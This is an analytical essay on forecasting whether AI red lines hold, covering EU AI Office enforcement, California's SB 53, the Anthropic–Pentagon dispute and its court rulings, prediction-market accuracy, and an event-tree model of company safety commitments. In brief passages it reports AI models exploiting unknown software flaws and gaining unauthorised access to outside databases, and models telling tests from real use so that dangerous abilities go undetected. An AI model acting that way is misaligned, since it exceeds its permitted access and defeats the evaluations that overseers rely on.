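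Lawfare's article also contains the closest thing to a forecast about the AI Office. It cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has since gained help from a panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

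More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces, because developers largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, for example, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it declined. Martino Lena thinks this choice is defensible, and it errs towards overstating the danger. But the decision was OpenAI's, and another developer could choose differently without clearly breaking a rule. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would improve the Office's access but would not give it a standard to enforce.

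### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) similarly relies on companies to design and publish their own safety practices, and state bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats some basic questions as unresolved a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. No state appears to have announced a penalty under any of these laws.

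Enforcement has been lacking even though, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A company can have a serious incident without breaking the law, whose central requirement is that it publish a framework and follow it. Companies that promise less in their frameworks will also find it easier to comply. The Carnegie report presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, so the number of fines may be a poor measure of whether it works.

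### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's threat

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved two conflicting declared red lines. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its only real sanction was to stop supplying the Pentagon. The limits caused no trouble for a long time, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

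That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

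At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and all other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This compellent threat had a clear demand and a deadline, but its two consequences contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. The contradiction gave observers some reason to suspect a bluff.

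Hegseth's spokesman posted the deadline on X, and hours later Amodei publicly refused. Benzinga's *Hegseth's Anthropic Ultimatum Expires Today* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Threats do not change our position." At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

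The government therefore carried out its threat in full, and slightly early. It did not use the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth had presented that only as an alternative.

Anthropic also kept to its red line, even though it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about staying. Counting the restrictions it gave up during the talks makes its record look less firm.

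Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its earlier promise to pause, took effect on the day Hegseth set his deadline. Anthropic had justified the change by arguing that stopping alone achieves little while rivals carry on. The same argument applied to its dispute with the Pentagon, since OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, yet Anthropic kept its military limits. The most likely explanation is that keeping those limits meant turning down one customer, while keeping the promise to pause might have meant stopping development of its main product for an unknown period. This is an inference from two decisions, and Amodei's strong personal views on surveillance and autonomous weapons may have mattered as much.

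The government kept negotiating with Anthropic after punishing it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, the Pentagon official leading the talks emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April the government began discussing how agencies could use Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described officials defending the designation in court in May while working out how to use the model against cyber threats.

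### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a statute meant to guard against sabotage of military systems by an adversary.

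Lin relied partly on timing in her order. The record did not mention a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. She also noted that the government now accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not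 cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly refuses some uses is a security risk, and about how far a court should defer to the Pentagon in wartime. Lin thought the government had offered no good reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

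The Pentagon still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Lin's ruling against the wider measures stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The threat still counts as enforced for scoring, because the government imposed the consequence it had announced. But a company deciding whether to defy such a threat also needs to know how long the punishment will last, which depends on judges as well as on the official who made the threat.

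### What forecasters expected

Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, were betting on the dispute by 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum. It is unclear whether they expected him to carry it out, because by early March Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) listed the question of a designation as settled "Yes" and gave no price. Manifold had ruled on 27 February, in its notes on the question, that a report of the legal paperwork being filed was enough for a "Yes", whatever Anthropic did in court.

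Past threats gave forecasters conflicting evidence. Trump had carried out about a quarter of his tariff threats, while American presidents had carried out every explicit military ultimatum that a target defied. Hegseth's threat was as precise as an ultimatum, and it was easy to carry out because the Pentagon had other suppliers. A forecaster who considered those features would have done better than one who relied on Trump's reputation for backing down.

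More is known about forecasts of what would happen next. The early March forecasts come from the same market and a second Manifold market on how the dispute would end. The mid-May forecasts come from two Polymarket markets, *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* (2026) and *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* (2026).

| Forecast | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
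|---|---|---|---|
| A judge grants an injunction against the Pentagon (March) | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| The government uses the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic (March) | 13% | No | 0.02 |
| Anthropic accepts "all lawful use" (March) | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| The two sides reach a deal by 31 May (May) | 14% | No | 0.02 |
| The two sides reach a deal by 30 June (May) | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| The Pentagon's designation ends by 31 May (May) | 16% | No | 0.03 |

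These forecasts were good, with an average score of 0.03. Someone who answered 10% to every question would have scored 0.14, because they would have been far off on the injunction. Traders gave the injunction a 73% chance before Anthropic had sued. But six questions about one dispute are too few to show skill, and the markets were thin. The Manifold market on the Pentagon had 65 traders, and the Polymarket contract on the designation had only about $1,500 in trades.

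The second Manifold market also had a question on whether an injunction against the designation would last six months without another court blocking it. The price was 54%, which implies about a 74% chance of survival once a judge had granted one (0.54 ÷ 0.73). Lin's injunction was one day short of six months old when the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute. That ruling did not block her injunction, which her August judgment had already made unnecessary. On a strict reading, the answer is probably "Yes", but that would seem unfair to a trader who had bet on whether Anthropic would be free of the label. Polymarket avoided this problem in its question on a deal by specifying that a court victory would count only if Anthropic also got its contract back or signed a new one.

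Observers also predicted the D.C. Circuit's ruling correctly. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the court seemed sceptical. Four months later, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Questions at a hearing can be misleading, but observers also had earlier evidence, because the same judges had refused in April to suspend the supply-risk designation.

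Two further forecasts remain open. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave Anthropic a 5% chance of winning a publicly confirmed defence contract worth at least $100 million by 2027. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but estimating how often it does so would also require counting the similar rulings it left alone.

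### An international agreement by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign for governments to set limits on AI together. It began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with about 200 prominent signatories. By July 2026, the French version of its site, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, listed more than 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

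The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they had announced no such agreement.

The campaign set the date and no government had promised to meet it, so missing it would not be a failure to enforce a red line. Anyone who had expected the campaign to succeed on time would be wrong, but the signatories urged governments to act without predicting that they would. No one seems to have published a probability that governments would act by then.

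Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines to treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright instead of managing their risks. Inspectors can find chemical weapons, as they have in Syria, and every government can recognise them, but there is no comparable agreement on how to tell that an AI model has become too dangerous. The Call proposes to build on companies' voluntary commitments, some of which companies have already rewritten. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that Jackson and colleagues place at the start of efforts to set AI red lines, but the statement did not create a body to enforce it.

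Another statement of that kind could therefore be enough to resolve a question on whether governments will "agree on AI red lines" by some later date as "Yes". To find out whether observers expect limits that someone will enforce, the question would have to require a binding text, a named enforcer and a penalty.

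## How can a forecaster estimate whether an AI red line will hold?

A forecaster can split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each step from the most similar cases, and multiply the probabilities. For a company's promise to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, this tends to give a low chance that the company pauses and a higher chance that it keeps its promise, because it doesn't need to pause if the safeguards are ready in time.

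### What carries over from threats between states

In a dispute between states, one state decides whether to cross the red line and the state that declared it decides how to respond. An AI company makes both decisions about its own red line. It builds the model that could cross the line, runs the tests that would detect a crossing, can rewrite the rule beforehand, and loses money if it stops.

Historical enforcement rates are therefore a poor starting point for estimating whether a company's line will hold. They describe how leaders respond when someone else defies them. Targets also tend to cross weak lines, which lowers those rates, and nothing similar happens with a company's line.

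Competitors can't cross a company's red line as an adversary could, but they largely determine how much the company loses by stopping. A close race increases that loss, which is c in the inequality for audience costs, v + a > c. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to how far ahead a company is than to how firmly its leaders speak. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He was writing about AI development in general, and holding back one model is a much smaller step.

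Some findings about states probably also apply to AI companies. Whoever declares a red line has fewer ways to avoid enforcing it if the stated consequence is specific rather than vague. Observers misjudged Obama and Putin by assuming that each leader feared the same harm the observers did, and outsiders can easily make that mistake about a chief executive.

Threats that governments make against AI companies need less adjustment. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was an ordinary compellent threat against a separate party, which chose to defy it.

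### Writing a question that can be settled

In November 2026, a question about whether Anthropic would say that a *model* had met its threshold for automated AI research would have settled as No, while a similar question about the *company* would have settled as Yes. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies the model), dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

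The question should also specify which version of the policy applies. In July 2026 Anthropic changed this threshold again, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". To cross it, progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help and also twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If AI kept overall progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, that could have counted as a crossing in June but not in August.

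A forecaster also needs to define "release". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's policy 25% on its commitment to halt development. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but does not promise to stop developing it, and some passages of the policy rule out only public deployment. Amazon could therefore use such a model internally and claim to have kept its promise.

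A question can also be too strict. In 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under the first version of its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days after a three-month deadline. The delay did little harm, but it meant that the answer to "Will Anthropic follow its policy to the letter?" was No.

Finally, the question should specify what happens if the company rewrites its policy. Habryka's Manifold question did this by counting a looser replacement as No. A workable version might read: "If Company A announces before 1 July 2027 that one of its models has reached the biological weapons threshold in today's version of its policy, will it keep that model from all customers until the safeguards listed in today's version are in place?" Later changes to the policy would not affect the answer.

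### Choosing comparable cases

A forecaster needs a separate set of past cases for each step, because no single set fits the whole event. The three company lines that held as first written are good evidence about whether companies install filters they have already built, but little evidence about whether a company would give up a release.

There is much more evidence on the chance of a rewrite. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, covering 12 pairs of consecutive versions. By Zhu's counts, the later version weakened, removed or relocated 230 of about 540 commitments. (Relocated commitments survived only in another document or as non-binding recommendations.) The other 57% or so got through the revision without being loosened. At that rate, if a company revises its policy twice before a model reaches the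 line, a commitment has about a one-in-three chance of surviving both revisions.

This rate should be treated with caution because language models did most of the coding and no human besides Zhu checked it. The main count also leaves out Anthropic's smaller updates. Zhu traced one of these separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic changed only 5 of 61 commitments in substance, whereas it had loosened 56 of 69 in the rewrite just before. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the next revision will be a routine update or a rewrite.

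### A worked example

The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that reaches a certain threshold until specified safeguards are ready, and one of its models has now reached that threshold.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| The company says that the model has reached the threshold | 80% |
| The safeguards are not ready | 70% |
| The company does not rewrite the policy first | 60% |
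| The company withholds the release | 40% |

The company pauses only if it announces the crossing (0.8), its safeguards aren't ready (0.7), it doesn't rewrite the policy (0.6) and it then follows the policy (0.4). The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 13%. The company also keeps its promise if it announces the crossing and the safeguards are ready, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The total chance that it keeps its promise is therefore about 37%. Otherwise, it never admits the crossing (20%), rewrites the policy (22%) or openly breaks it (20%).

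The method is an event tree, which engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. For example, a company that has admitted crossing the line before its safeguards are ready is probably more candid than most, so it should be less likely to then quietly rewrite the rule.

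The next table changes one input at a time by 20 points in each direction.

| Input changed | Chance of a pause | Chance the company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the crossing: 60% or 100% | 10% or 17% | 28% or 47% |
| Safeguards not ready: 50% or 90% | 10% or 17% | 50% or 25% |
| Does not rewrite the policy: 40% or 80% | 9% or 18% | 33% or 42% |
| Withholds the release: 20% or 60% | 7% or 20% | 31% or 44% |

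Whether a company keeps its promise depends most on the state of its safeguards, while its willingness to withhold a release is the main factor in whether it pauses. Delays in building safeguards make a pause more likely but make the company less likely to keep its promise. Observers who judge good faith by whether a company pauses will therefore underrate one that prepared early.

The estimate also depends on which facts the forecaster takes as given. If the company has already admitted crossing the red line, the chance that it keeps its promise rises to 47%. If its safeguards are also known to be unready, the chance falls to 24%. The 24% figure comes closest to measuring the company's resolve.

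The example leaves out some possibilities. A company might loosen its safeguards and then declare them ready, as Anthropic did with its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It might also pause for reasons unrelated to the line, as Anthropic did in November. If there were a separate 10% chance of such a pause, the total chance of a pause would be about 22%.

### Adjusting the steps

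Stakes, outside verification and the power to amend the rule each mainly affect one step, so adjusting the final figure for them as well would count them twice.

The chance that a company will withhold a finished model depends on the stakes. It is clearly above zero, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But both companies made these decisions at the time and could set their own terms. If a company needs the model to raise money or catch up with a rival, a 40% chance of withholding it is probably too high. Halving that to 20% would cut the chance of a pause to 7%.

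Verification affects whether a company admits it has crossed a red line. In August, Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Someone who read only the public version would have underestimated the chance of an early announcement.

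Anthropic's policy also has a gap, because it guarantees outside review only if the company itself has judged a model to be over the threshold for automated research. Outside review is most useful when a company has failed to notice or admit that a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, which partly closes the gap.

Even an honest company can fail to notice that its model has crossed a red line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

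Whether a red line holds depends partly on who can change it and how. Anthropic's board can approve a change that takes effect the day the company publishes it, so outsiders may get no warning. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a changelog and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. None of these rules stops a company from weakening a line just before a model reaches it.

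Forecasters should also compare the old and new texts of a developer's commitments rather than rely on the developer's account of what changed. Zhu found that developers' accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. The accounts left 70% of the weakened commitments unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare or check

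Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies' thresholds are often too different to compare and too dependent on private tests to audit. Forecasters can't pool crossings from different companies if they aren't the same kind of event, and the samples are already small. If nobody outside the company can establish that a crossing occurred, the forecast may never be resolved. Some thresholds are not written down. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that they are often implicit in how a company chooses to respond.

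AI companies differ in how they treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model is expected to cause. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

For automated AI research, all three companies refer to the speed of progress but measure it differently. OpenAI's threshold is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Zhu notes that the company announced this revision as a sharpening of its thresholds.

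Imprecise reports of a doubling add to the confusion. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's policy uses a different comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with unusual access, METR could not determine whether the true figure was above or below two.

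Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which a company crosses the line when its AI progress runs at at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double the normal rate, also produces 12 extra months of progress, but over a period four times as long.

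The index used to measure progress combines many benchmark scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, up from 145 for an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier, which is a gain of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times the trend, well short of five times. Comparing Mythos Preview with a more recent predecessor gives 3.3 times the trend.

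Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation, and a forecaster can extend the trend. But it measures the pace of progress without showing whether AI caused it. A line based on it would also have been crossed later than Anthropic's own, which the company said in November had been met at a speed-up of around two. Agreeing on a low common standard makes crossings easier to forecast but doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

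One proposed red line for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with the computing budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts all fixed in advance. The line is crossed when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. No model completed the attack before 2026. Then GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

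With the chosen type of interval, a single success counts as a crossing, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Unless a neutral party sets the number, a company could make a crossing less likely by running fewer attempts.

### Wording that would help

A line that outsiders could predict and check might read: "If a model completes this attack at least twice in 50 attempts, under these fixed conditions, we will not let anyone outside the safety team use it until a named outside reviewer confirms that the listed safeguards work. We will publish any change to this rule 90 days before it takes effect." A forecaster could estimate the success rate from earlier models, would know that the rule covers internal use, and would have 90 days' notice of any change. Changes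 would be much easier to follow if developers listed every material one and said whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, as Zhu proposes.

Even a precise line can mislead a forecaster, because a company that has drawn it in the wrong place will want to move it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models had already passed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if the wording was taken literally, since they gave "significant help" to people working on such weapons. It said that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording, which it did in May. Someone who relied on the original text would have correctly forecast a crossing but misjudged how the company would respond.

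A notice period is better than vague wording for dealing with badly drawn red lines. It lets the company correct a line, but not in the week when a model reaches it.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Critics can fairly object that a few dissimilar cases cannot support a figure like 13%. Companies have kept three of seven lines as first written, but a record that short is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 82%. Most of the cases come from one company, so they are not independent. No company has had to choose between a release and a written promise to withhold it. Jackson and colleagues add that event trees suit reactors because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for advanced AI.

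Anterola and colleagues faced this problem with biological weapons. They declined to set a threshold because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to check the experts' estimates against. The 40% estimate for withholding a release is also a guess, with almost no past cases to check it against.

Small errors in the inputs also compound. If each input in the example could be off by up to 10 percentage points, the chance of a pause could be anywhere from 6% to 25%, and the chance that the promise is kept could be from 22% to 55%.

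Those ranges are still useful because in all of them a pause is unlikely, and less likely than the company keeping its promise. A forecaster should report the range and the inputs, and treat 13% as very roughly one in eight. Anyone who relies on a company's promise is already guessing whether it will hold, even if they never give a number. Some people made career decisions relying on Anthropic's promise to pause, and even a crude estimate of the chance that the company would rewrite it might have made them more cautious.

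Forecasters can also improve most of these inputs, unlike estimates of biological attacks. Companies release models and revise their policies every few months, so forecasters can regularly score their predictions about whether a company will admit crossing a line, whether its safeguards will be ready and whether it will rewrite its policy. The estimate of whether a company will withhold a release will remain the weakest input until a company has to make that decision while its written promise is still in force.
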